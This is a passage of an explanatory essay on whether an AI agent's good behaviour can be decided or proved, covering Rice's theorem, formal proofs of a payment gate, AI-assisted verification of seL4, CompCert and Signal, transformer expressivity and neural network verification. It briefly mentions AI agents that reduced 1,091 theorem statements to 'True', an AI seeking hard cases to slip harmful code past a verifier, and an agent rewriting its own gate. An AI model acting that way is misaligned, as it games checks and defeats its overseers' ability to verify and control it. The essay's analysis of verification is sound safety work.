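This works for containment if a leak means that the secret appears in the machine's memory or output. We can write a program that simulates M on w in a code in which the secret can't appear. If M halts, the program writes out the secret and then erases it, so it leaks. If M runs forever, the program never writes the secret or outputs anything, so it is contained. Therefore no algorithm can recognise contained machines in this sense. The result is very close to Turing's 1936 theorem, which was also about whether a machine ever prints a particular symbol.

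### Do time limits help?

Morality with a time limit takes more care to analyse, because the program can no longer run a simulation without limit. Englert and colleagues had already considered a version of their story in which the engineer promises that her software runs in linear time. This means that, for some fixed number c, it stops within c·n + c steps on any input of n symbols. The robot may rely on this promise.

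A time limit doesn't help, for the same reason that the invoice rule stays undecidable over programs that always halt. On an input of n symbols, the software could simulate M on w for n steps and send the trolley towards the workers only if M has halted by then. The software would always stop in time. So even among programs that meet the time limit, no algorithm can pick out the harmless ones. If "moral" means "harmless and fast enough", and the limit grows in proportion to the length of the input, then being moral is undecidable even though it is syntactic.

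Often we can't check the time limit either. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) studied whether a given machine always stops within T(n) steps on inputs of n symbols. For Turing machines with several tapes, this is undecidable exactly when T(n) is at least n + 1 for every n. The proof uses a machine that simulates another program for n + 1 steps, using its input to count them. The machine then stops if the program is still running and loops forever if the program has halted, so it meets the limit exactly when the program runs forever.

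If T(n) is below n + 1 for at least one n, the question is decidable, because a machine that meets the limit has no time to read beyond the first n symbols of any input, so a finite number of trial runs is enough. Machines with only one tape are slower at simulating other programs while counting their steps, and Gajser shows that some growing limits are also decidable for these machines, including any limit C·n + D where C and D are known whole numbers.

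Fox's bus has a fixed deadline, and here the objection succeeds. Suppose a moral program must always decide within K steps, however long its input is. In K steps it can read at most K symbols. We can run it for K steps on every input of up to K symbols and look at each decision, so the trait is decidable, as long as we can tell a moral decision from an immoral one. (The number of inputs grows exponentially with K, so the check would usually be far too slow to carry out.)

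The advantage disappears if the machine remembers things between decisions. Suppose the invoice agent must deal with each invoice within one minute but may keep notes of any length. It could simulate M a little further with each invoice, save its progress, and send 20,000 dollars without approval once M halts. It would meet every deadline, yet no algorithm could tell, for every such agent, whether it will ever break the rule. Real machines have limited memory, which is why Melo and colleagues, whose proposal Gumbau Mezquita criticises, want AI systems that are finite and always halt.

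### The general verifier

No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it is good. This holds for every exact definition of "good" that depends only on a program's input-output table and that some programs meet and others don't. It also holds for many definitions that mention memory or running time, but each of those needs its own proof, and a fixed time limit can make the question decidable.

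A search can catch every program that breaks a simple prohibition, but it may not catch every program that leaks a secret. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* considers a program that receives one of two secret memos and must publish the same report in either case. Given one memo, the program publishes "0" at once. Given the other, it simulates M on w and publishes "0" only if the simulation halts. If M runs forever, the reports differ because one of them stays empty, but no observer can confirm this, since the missing "0" might still appear. A similar program, which publishes its memo if M halts and otherwise stays silent, shows that no search can confirm every program that keeps the secret. So neither leaking nor keeping the secret is semi-decidable.

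The paper also shows how to construct, for any given sound verifier, a good program that the verifier fails to pass. The program is an agent that searches for evidence on which the verifier would pass the agent itself, and sends 20,000 dollars without approval if it finds any. If the verifier passed the agent, the agent would make the payment, and the verifier would have passed a rule-breaker. A sound verifier never does that, so the search never succeeds and the agent never sends the money. The agent therefore obeys the rule, but the verifier can't pass it. The agent's text consists of the verifier plus an extra part whose length stays about the same however long the verifier is. In the paper's examples, which used four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra part took 938 to 949 characters.

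Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. The same paper reports an experiment on 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30% of those that did so, but running it for 128 steps missed none, excluding programs whose status the experiment could not settle. These programs are tiny, though, and code written by an AI system is not random. An AI trying to get a harmful program past a verifier could look for the hard cases, just as a developer who wants a verifiable system can try to avoid them.

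## Can one particular AI system be proved to behave well?

The company with the invoice agent needs a verdict only on the agent it is about to connect to its bank account, not on every possible program, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule one out. Programmers have proved exact statements about large programs for decades, at great expense, and AI systems have recently made such proofs much cheaper. Proofs are harder for a system whose main part is a trained neural network, because nobody chose its weights for reasons that a proof could follow.

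### The order of the quantifiers

Rice's theorem implies that for every verifier there is a program it fails to judge correctly. Showing that some AI system is beyond all verification would require a stronger statement, that there is a single program which every verifier fails to judge correctly. The two statements differ in the order of "for every" and "there is", and the first does not imply the second. Similarly, the fact that for every whole number there is a larger one does not imply that there is a whole number larger than all the others.

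The second statement is false. As noted earlier, either "always yes" or "always no" is right for any single agent, but it can be hard to know which. A company deciding whether to trust the agent with its money needs a reason that other people can check, and even a correct guess doesn't provide one. For one particular system, the question is therefore whether anyone can find a proof.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues against Alfonseca and colleagues that a particular program can be predictable even though no procedure predicts all programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. In an online discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that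 AIs can't determine much*, the questioner asks how one agent could learn anything from another agent's source code. One reply points out that in some languages, such as Coq (now called Rocq), every program that passes the type checker is sure to halt.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it adds correctly. Take a program that receives two numbers, a and b, and runs some machine T for a steps. If T has halted by then, the program returns a + b − 1, and otherwise it returns a + b. This program adds correctly exactly when T runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for every T. Engineers can still build calculators because they need only one circuit that adds, and they choose one they understand.

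CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That is probably true of programs that pay invoices, but short and natural programs, such as one that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, can be very hard to predict.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the point about particular programs, which is why they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, and we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle. Banning arbitrary code is stricter than necessary, and it would make many of today's agents less useful, since they write and run code. An agent can run arbitrary code harmlessly if that code has no way to reach the bank,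 and then only the barrier between the code and the bank needs a proof. CSER concedes that a program may be predictable in principle and still too complex to predict in practice.

### How a finite proof covers infinitely many runs

A short proof can sometimes show that an agent obeys the rule on every one of infinitely many possible inputs, which testing cannot do. Suppose only one component of the agent, the gate, can send instructions to the bank. If a proposed payment is at most 10,000 dollars, the gate pays it. If the payment is larger, the gate looks in the company's log for a manager's approval of that payment, and pays only if it finds one.

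Let S be the statement "every payment above 10,000 dollars so far came after its approval". Then:

- Before the gate has done anything, S is true because there are no payments.
- If S is true and the gate does something other than pay, S stays true.
- If S is true and the gate pays 10,000 dollars or less, S stays true, because it concerns only larger payments.
- If S is true and the gate pays more than 10,000 dollars, it has just found the approval, so S stays true.

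So S is true after every step of every run, no matter which invoices arrive or how long the agent works. Programmers call such a statement an invariant.

The proof assumes that only the gate can reach the bank and that only managers can write approvals in the log. It doesn't depend on how the rest of the agent chooses which payments to propose, so that part could be a language model with any weights.

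### Checking a finished proof

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. A program can check it by comparing each line with the axioms and rules, then comparing the last line with the statement to be proved. This check always ends, so it is decidable whether a text is a proof of a given statement.

Whether a statement has a proof is only semi-decidable in general, by a search through all possible texts. Finding a proof can therefore take centuries even when checking it takes minutes. It doesn't matter who found the proof, so a company can accept one from an AI system it doesn't trust, provided that it checks the proof itself.

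On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Nobody could have read it overnight, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The certificate rests on four findings:

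- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how long some of these checks took. One checker checked the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. A third reached its default step limit on five of the 175,187 modules, because a single step in Lean can stand for a long calculation. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

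A checker confirms that a proof proves its statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the one they wanted. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a set of tools for Lean, warns that a file can compile without proving the intended theorem, for instance because its author has added a new axiom. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *CompCert4Lean*, where they used AI agents to translate a large body of proofs into Lean. Their first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to the single word "True". Lean would have accepted a proof of each one, since "True" is trivial to prove. Similarly, a valid proof that the invoice agent obeys a rule would be useless if the rule forbade nothing.

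### What a proof costs

The classic example of a verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls what each program may do with the computer's memory and devices. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes seL4's proof as a series of layers. An abstract specification sets out what the kernel should do, a more detailed one sets out how, and the proof connects both to the kernel's C code. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), the proof rules out crashes and undefined behaviour, and later proofs added guarantees about confidentiality and integrity.

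Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported the original proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which roughly nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team designed the kernel with verification in mind and avoided features of C that would have made the proof harder. Verifying CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine instructions, took less work, but still a lot. According to Wang and colleagues, its first verified version had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years.

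Until recently, AI could do only part of this work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert as a "project manager". In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* gave an example of a seL4 theorem that language models kept failing to prove, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

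Four months later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported that Claude had proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days. The researchers gave Claude each lemma, ran the Coq checker on its attempt, and returned any error messages, for up to thirty attempts, without expert help. Claude also proved all 318 theorems in another library, where earlier AI provers had managed about one in eight. People had already published proofs of these lemmas and theorems, and Claude may have seen them in training. The experiment also doesn't show that an AI can work out what needs proving in a new system, because people had already written the statements to be proved.

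The translation of CompCert also started from finished proofs. One expert directed AI agents for about six weeks, and the agents completed all 4,908 recorded proofs. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then worked for 24 hours to improve the translated compiler. Programs compiled with Astra's version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert, although part of this gain predated Astra's work. After these changes, the theorem that the compiler preserves the meaning of programs still had a complete proof. This matters for maintenance because changing a verified program can invalidate its proof.

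AI systems have also verified software that had no earlier proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working from the compiled code. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives more detail. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it fails. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so they could not all be tested. The proofs come to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

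Google DeepMind's agents did similar work on Signal, a messaging app. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though Kohli and Chaudhuri say only "over three million". As a check, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each violated a security theorem.

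There is only a rough estimate of what an AI-written proof for seL4 would cost. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplies the kernel's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by 12.60 dollars, the average cost per benchmark problem reported for one AI prover, and gets 0.9 to 1.8 million dollars. The paper calls such costs prohibitive, but 20 person-years of expert work at, say, 150,000 dollars a year would cost 3 million. The estimate assumes that the prover would succeed on seL4's goals and that they are no harder than the benchmark problems. Human experts were still extending the seL4 proofs in 2026. In June, the company Proofcraft (2026) finished verifying a version for real-time systems and described it as "years in the making".

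Making a proof easier to produce doesn't close the gaps in what it covers. The Signal proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging and leaves out key generation. It also relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to get right. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tested a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with random inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime. The proof didn't cover the runtime, which is the software that runs Lean programs. Similarly, even a perfect proof about the invoice agent's gate wouldn't make payments safe if the bank also accepted instructions by email.

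### A network that nobody wrote with a proof

The people who wrote seL4 knew why each check in the code was there, and their proof spelled out those reasons. A neural network's weights are billions of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts, a little at a time, to make the outputs fit examples better. Nobody can point to the weights that make the agent ask for approval. Even if the network never proposes an unapproved payment of 20,000 dollars, there may be no short reason why.

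This weakens the comparison with calculators. Engineers get around Rice's theorem by choosing a design they understand, but AI developers don't choose their networks that way. Some people therefore argue that design, code and proof have to develop together, and that it is hopeless to start verifying an opaque network after training.

The 123 libraries show that ordinary code can be verified after it is written. Their programmers weren't planning for a proof, but Claude found one. Those programmers understood what they were writing, though, and "never fails on an input of up to 64 megabytes" is an exact and narrow requirement. A language model's judgement about suspicious invoices has neither advantage. But unlike an arbitrary program, a network has a regular structure that a verifier can exploit, and researchers have proved some exact properties of networks.

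The other option is to arrange the system so that the proof doesn't depend on the network. CompCert takes a similar approach with its register allocator, which decides which values the processor keeps in its fastest storage. In Wang and colleagues' version, the allocator isn't proved correct, but a verified checker examines each result, so a mistake by the allocator can't lead to a wrong translation. The gate plays the same role as this checker for the invoice agent, and the agent's four-step proof holds for every possible network.

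Such a proof covers only what the gate can check. It guarantees that no unapproved payment exceeds 10,000 dollars, but not that the agent pays the right supplier or never persuades a manager to approve a fraudulent invoice. It also doesn't cover an agent that can rewrite the gate, unless the rewriting has been proved safe too.

### Programs that set theory cannot settle

Some agents obey the invoice rule, but the usual framework of mathematics contains no proof that they do. The Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that no search can confirm every agent that obeys the rule, not even a search through all the proofs in a proof system. So every proof system that never proves anything false lacks a proof for some agent that obeys the rule, though another proof system may contain one.

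One example uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. An agent could ignore its invoices and check every possible text in turn to see whether it is a ZFC proof that 0 = 1. If it finds one, it sends 20,000 dollars without approval. The agent therefore obeys the rule if and only if ZFC is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. A ZFC proof that the agent obeys the rule would also prove that ZFC is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the agent obeys the rule but ZFC can't prove that it does.

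Such a program can be fairly small. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson, 2016) describes a Turing machine with 7,910 states, each roughly one entry in its table of instructions. ZFC cannot prove that this machine runs forever if ZFC is consistent, though the machine presumably does. Later constructions have fewer than 750 states.

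Stronger axioms can settle particular cases. If we add to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is consistent, we can prove that the agent above obeys the rule. But a new agent could search for a contradiction in the enlarged theory, and that theory, if consistent, could not prove that the new agent obeys the rule.

A proof about a program's behaviour may exist even if nobody has found one. Yedidia and Aaronson also built a machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In 2016 nobody knew whether it would halt, and Alpöge's proof now shows that it runs forever. A long, unsuccessful search for a proof is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

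The company can turn down any agent that comes without a proof. It would lose nothing by turning down the agent that searches for contradictions in ZFC, since that agent never pays an invoice. Someone could put the same search inside an otherwise useful agent, but the company could then ask for a version without the search.

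## Does it matter that real AI systems are finite?

The undecidability proofs so far have relied on something unlimited, either infinitely many inputs or a memory that never fills up. The server that runs the invoice agent has a fixed amount of memory, and the language model inside the agent can process only a limited amount of text at a time. These limits make many undecidable questions decidable, but answering them would often take more computation than anyone could carry out.

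### Listing every prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once, and its numerical precision is the number of bits it uses for each number in its calculations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that use a step called attention to combine information from different positions in the text. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) treat a trained transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision as a function that turns any text of N tokens into a probability for each possible next token.

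That function has finitely many inputs, so we can decide any exact question about a single pass through the model by running the model on every prompt, as with the agents that read 300 binary digits. For example, we can find out whether any prompt makes "approve" the most likely next token. The same method works for whole answers if the model must stop when its window is full. A limited supply of random numbers adds only finitely many cases to check.

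The check has to use the same arithmetic as the deployed model. When a computer rounds its results, the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*), so two servers with identical weights may have slightly different tables.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the window has 1,000 positions, enough for a few pages of text. There are then (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length prompts. At a million prompts a second, we could test every two-token prompt in under three hours. Three-token prompts would take 32 years, four-token prompts three million years, and full-length prompts more than 10⁴⁹⁸⁶ years. Many current models have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

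### Writing out intermediate steps

A model can also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. In *Attention is Turing-Complete*, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) proved that transformers of this general kind can carry out any computation, if their attention picks out only the highest-scoring positions and their numbers can have unlimited precision.

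*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's computational power depends on the number of chain-of-thought steps. Let n be the length of the input.

- With no intermediate steps, transformers can solve only a small class of problems. Under standard assumptions, they can't always tell whether a network of one-way streets connects two given places.
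- With about log n steps, they gain little.
- With about n steps, they can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once.
- With t steps, they can simulate t steps of a Turing machine. If t can be any polynomial in n, they solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

The constructions assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. More importantly here, they let the precision grow in proportion to the logarithm of the total length of the text. Doubling the text adds only a fixed number of bits, but a long enough computation will still need more bits than any limit chosen in advance.

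Cui and colleagues therefore argue that such proofs describe a family of ever larger transformers, not one deployed model. They compare such a family to a series of electronic circuits. For any problem that a computer can solve, engineers could in principle design one circuit for inputs of 10 bits, another for 11 bits, and so on, but none of these circuits is a universal computer. Some proofs keep the precision constant, but then the window has to grow.

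A single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even if it can write unlimited steps. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved this for a standard design in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. In a very long text, rounding makes the model's position information repeat in a cycle and reduces some attention weights to zero. For example, no fixed transformer of this kind can correctly compute all the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, each of which has a different answer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) gives a stricter limit for short chains of thought. With constant precision and about log n steps, transformers solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which excludes even checking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

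### Adding a loop and a memory

The invoice agent combines a transformer with software that selects which text the model sees next, saves notes and runs tools. Cui and colleagues show that this software can have more effect than the model on what the whole system can compute.

Suppose that whenever the window fills up, the software has the model summarize the old text and replaces that text with the summary. The system then carries forward only what fits in the window, so it is no more powerful than a finite automaton. It can't check whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical, but we can decide whether it ever breaks the invoice rule, even over infinitely many inputs, by listing the states it can reach.

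Now suppose the software keeps the text in a queue. At each step the model reads the front of the queue, and the software deletes the first token and adds the model's new token to the back, so the queue always stays as long as the original input. Such systems are exactly as powerful as Turing machines whose memory is proportional to the length of the input, even if the window holds only two tokens. For any one input, we can decide what the system will do, because the queue has finitely many possible contents, and if the contents ever repeat, the system is in a loop.

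But the invoice question becomes undecidable again when asked about all inputs, for the same reason as with programs that always halt. An agent could simulate another program in the memory space its input takes up, and send 20,000 dollars without approval if that program halts before the space runs out.

A system can be Turing-complete if its model can read and write an unlimited outside memory, or if its software can run Python programs, whatever the model is like. In the construction by Qiao and colleagues, one transformer decides whether to stop, another carries out the next step, and simple tools update the memory. Each round performs one step of a Turing machine, and the transformers' precision doesn't have to grow with the input.

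| What happens to text that doesn't fit | Does the system break the rule on this input? | Does it ever break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarises it | decidable | decidable |
| It waits in a queue as long as the input | decidable | semi-decidable |
| It goes into an unlimited memory | semi-decidable | semi-decidable |

The bottom row can apply to a single agent. If it can run any program that a prompt describes, then, as with HaltHarm, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether it will break the rule. (A gate that blocks all unapproved large payments would still make the answer "no" for every prompt.)

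Qiao and colleagues also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing 1 to 30 operators. At 30 operators, agents built on three language models were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same models answering in one go. On short expressions the agents sometimes did no better, or did worse, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. This experiment measured reliability on short tasks, so it is not evidence for or against Turing-completeness.

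Real AI systems have limited memory. Suppose each message that reaches the invoice agent has a maximum length, and everything the agent carries over from one message to the next, including the log of approvals, fits in m bits. The memory then has at most 2ᵐ possible contents. If some series of messages leads to a forbidden payment, the shortest such series never produces the same contents twice, because otherwise we could cut out the messages in between and get a shorter one. It therefore has at most 2ᵐ messages. So we can decide whether the agent will ever break the rule, however many years it runs, by checking every series up to that length. The limit is about a million messages with 20 bits of memory, and a number with more than 2.4 million digits with one megabyte.

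### How hard is it to check a transformer?

Listing every case is the crudest method, and a cleverer one might be much faster. Complexity theorists study how fast the best possible method is in the worst case.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. They asked how hard it is to determine whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. If "accept" means "propose a forbidden payment", this is the invoice question for the model alone.

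The question is undecidable for an idealised type of transformer if the text can be any length. The proof uses a puzzle in which patterned tiles must be placed so that neighbouring edges match. The text describes an arrangement of the tiles, and the transformer accepts it if the edges match. No algorithm can tell, for every set of tiles, whether a solution exists. The question remains undecidable even if the transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

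If the text can have at most n tokens, the question becomes decidable. It is NP-complete when n itself counts toward the size of the problem. A forbidden prompt is then easy to check once somebody has found it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. If only the digits of n count toward the size, so that a limit of 1,000 adds four symbols, the question is NEXPTIME-complete, and no polynomial-time method exists.

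Fixed precision also makes the question decidable, even for texts of unlimited length. Sälzer and colleagues showed that the question is still at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME if the designer can choose any way of representing positions.

Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that the question is harder for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. It is EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers, so answering it takes memory exponential in the size of the transformer in the worst case. Checking whether two such transformers accept the same texts is just as hard.

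The proof constructs fairly small transformers that accept a text only if it correctly records counting to an enormous number. The transformer's size grows only polynomially in a parameter n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ tokens, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Such a transformer could reject every text anyone will ever write and still accept a longer one.

No such text fits into a real context window, so a company whose model has a fixed window can ignore this danger, though the NP-completeness result still applies. The question's complexity also depends on the model's design. It drops from EXPSPACE to NEXPTIME if every position attends only to earlier text and ties always go to the leftmost position.

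These are again worst-case results, and the proofs use transformers built to be hard to check, so a trained model may be easier to check. Exact questions are NP-hard even for much simpler neural networks, so the difficulty is not specific to transformers.

### Systems that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, proposed designing AI systems that can be checked exactly. A revised version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports*. Melo and colleagues assume that people have already written a "judge", a program that receives an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable.

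A simple neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. If its input has exactly L bits, we can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and give each result to the judge. A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers already stop it after a fixed number of steps. If they put the model inside an agent that can loop forever, the system is no longer guaranteed to halt.

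Melo and colleagues therefore want a step counter for the whole agent. Alternatively, after a certain number of rounds, a built-in parameter could force the model into a small set of final states that it can't leave. They suggest about 32 such states, few enough for experts to inspect each one.

They conclude that once a system is sure to halt, its other non-trivial properties, including alignment, become decidable, but this also requires a finite set of inputs. The invoice rule is undecidable even over programs that always halt, as the section on Rice's theorem showed. The neural network in their example meets this requirement because its input has a fixed length.

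A step counter can also restrict the inputs to a finite set if its limit is the same for every input, like the fixed deadline of Fox's driverless bus. A limit that grows with the input isn't enough. If the company restarts the agent every morning with yesterday's notes, the notes need a maximum size too.

The 2025 version also suggests giving the system a goal that includes stopping. Its score would be its reward minus a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter because only a system that really maximises the score has a reason to stop, and whether a trained system does so is the kind of question the proposal is supposed to make decidable.

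Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always halts can still be misaligned, and that checking it may take too long. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ cases, whereas a computer with one megabit of memory has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states. Even 2⁸⁰ is generous, because one machine checking a billion cases a second would take 38 million years, and millions of machines would still take years.

Checking whether a finite computer runs forever on a given input takes only about twice that computer's memory, although they also write that checking any finite computer requires a much larger one. If the computer has m bits of memory, a checker can simulate it and count up to 2ᵐ steps. If the computer hasn't stopped by then, it has repeated a state and will never stop. The checker needs m bits for the simulation and about m more for the counter. The difficulty is the time needed to run up to 2ᵐ steps.

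### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness only moves the undecidability somewhere else. The objection uses a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the relation "is connected to". A sentence of first-order logic describes such structures using "for every", "there is", "and", "or" and "not", as in "every computer is connected to some other computer". We can check whether a sentence is true in a given finite structure by going through its objects. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

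The proof turns a program's run into a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. Given a program M, we write a sentence which requires that the top row shows M's starting position, that each row follows from the one above by M's instructions, and that M halts in some row. If M halts, its run fits into a finite grid, so the sentence is true in some finite structure. If M runs forever, no finite structure makes the sentence true, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that decides whether a sentence is true in all finite structures would therefore decide the halting problem. In the terms used earlier, truth in all finite structures is refutable, since we can check the structures one by one for a counterexample.

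Gumbau Mezquita takes the structures to be possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them, but concedes that safety is decidable for any one fixed structure. Safety is therefore decidable in the company's case, because one agent on one server is one finite structure. If the company may buy a bigger server later, it can set a maximum size, and safety is still decidable because there are only finitely many configurations up to that size.

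The paper replies that an AI might modify itself, so a guarantee has to hold for whatever configuration comes next. But an agent that rewrites its program on the same server is still part of the same finite structure, because the program is stored in the server's memory. The theorem is relevant only if the agent can acquire more hardware with no limit fixed in advance.

Even then, a particular safety property may have a proof that works for every size. For example, the four-step proof about the invoice agent's gate does not depend on how much memory the server has. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a general method for all sentences. The objection is stronger against the claim that halting alone makes alignment decidable, because halting machines have no common size limit.

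Gumbau Mezquita also argues, more convincingly, that checking a single finite system can take too much computation. The paper's example is chess, which has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴. A perfect move therefore always exists and an algorithm could find it, but nobody can go through all the positions.

More generally, deciding whether a machine with m bits of memory can ever reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method solves every case. Even if correct, this belief doesn't imply the paper's claim that some cases require exponential time, because some running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

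### When the cost is too high

For small components, testing every case is a practical way to get an exact answer. The gate's decision depends only on the amount of a payment and whether the log contains an approval for it. If the gate accepts amounts of up to 10 million dollars in whole cents, there are a billion possible amounts and two billion cases. At a billion cases a second, a computer can test them all in two seconds. The language model has too many possible inputs for this method, since the number of possible five-token prompts exceeds the 2⁸⁰ cases that Melo and colleagues suggest as a limit.

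An exact answer can be practical to find even when the number of possible inputs is huge. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to list. But an engineer can prove it correct by showing that it handles each digit and each carry properly, and the same argument works for numbers of any length. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries also covered far more inputs than anyone could test.

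Finding an exact answer becomes impractical when there are too many cases to check one by one and no known regularity lets a single argument cover many of them. A large language model has too many possible prompts to check individually, so whether an exact answer is feasible depends on how much regularity a verifier can find in the weights and how narrow the question is.

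## Which properties of neural networks can be proved today?

A typical neural network has no loops, and each of its neurons multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies one simple function to the sum. Verifiers that use this simple structure can prove exact statements about some networks with millions of weights, mostly networks that classify images or control machines. Researchers have proved much less about language models, and most of those proofs concern single components.

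### A region of inputs and a set of outputs

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the region produces an acceptable output. Testing the inputs one by one can't prove this, because they are real numbers and the region usually contains infinitely many of them.

The most common property is robustness around one image. A 32 × 32-pixel photo of a cat, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers. The region contains every image in which each number differs from the photo's by at most two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An output is acceptable if "cat" gets the highest score. Even counting only whole-number colour values, the region can contain about 10²¹⁴⁷ images. A proof of robustness covers all of them, but not a second photo of the same cat.

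Some properties cover a whole class of situations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved such properties for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. A network receives five numbers about the aircraft and another aircraft nearby, and either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a turn. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course. They could state these rules exactly because each input is a physical quantity, whereas nobody has a comparable description of all photos of cats.

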